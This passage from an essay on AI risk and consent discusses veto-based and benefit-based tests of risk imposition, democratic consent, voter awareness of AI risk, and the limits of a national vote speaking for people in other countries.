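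Even if only one person in a million objected to a new AI system, there would be about 8,000 vetoes. A veto over building AI also protects only the people who object to building it. A dying man who hopes that AI will find a cure might object just as strongly to a pause, and nobody can respect both his veto and the farmer's.

Hansson has also proposed a test that does not require consent. As Maheshwari and Nyholm report it, one person may put another at risk if and only if the risk belongs to a wider social practice that benefits the person exposed. A man who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, even if he has never thought about the risk of being run over. Unaware people could benefit from AI in the same way, but someone would have to show that its development benefits the farmer and not just people on average. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must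 not involve domination, and they suggest giving the people at risk a role in the decisions.

Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democracy. In August 2025 he wrote that this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who were well informed about it, and that neither existed. Since then more people have become aware of the issue, but in the latest American survey only about a third of respondents named AI without prompting.

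This standard may be too strict. Few voters know how engineers test a bridge, but they can still authorise a government to decide which bridges are safe. They need someone who answers to them to know about the danger and have the power to act on it. Their representatives can do this when a danger is public but most people have not noticed it, but not when developers hide it. For 83 days after the Medicare breach, no Australian minister could have acted on the public's behalf, because OpenAI had not told the government.

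Voters who have never heard of AI risk can hardly blame politicians for ignoring it, so politicians have little reason to take it seriously. Informing voters may not be enough to change this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. A government elected to protect jobs and children might reduce the risk of extinction by regulating AI strictly, but its voters would not have decided how much of that risk to accept.

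People who voted on AI risk would at least also be accepting a risk to themselves, unlike a majority that voted to play Russian roulette on a sleeping minority. But they would also be deciding for children and for people in other countries. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a well-informed vote in the United States could not give consent for the farmer if she lives in another country.
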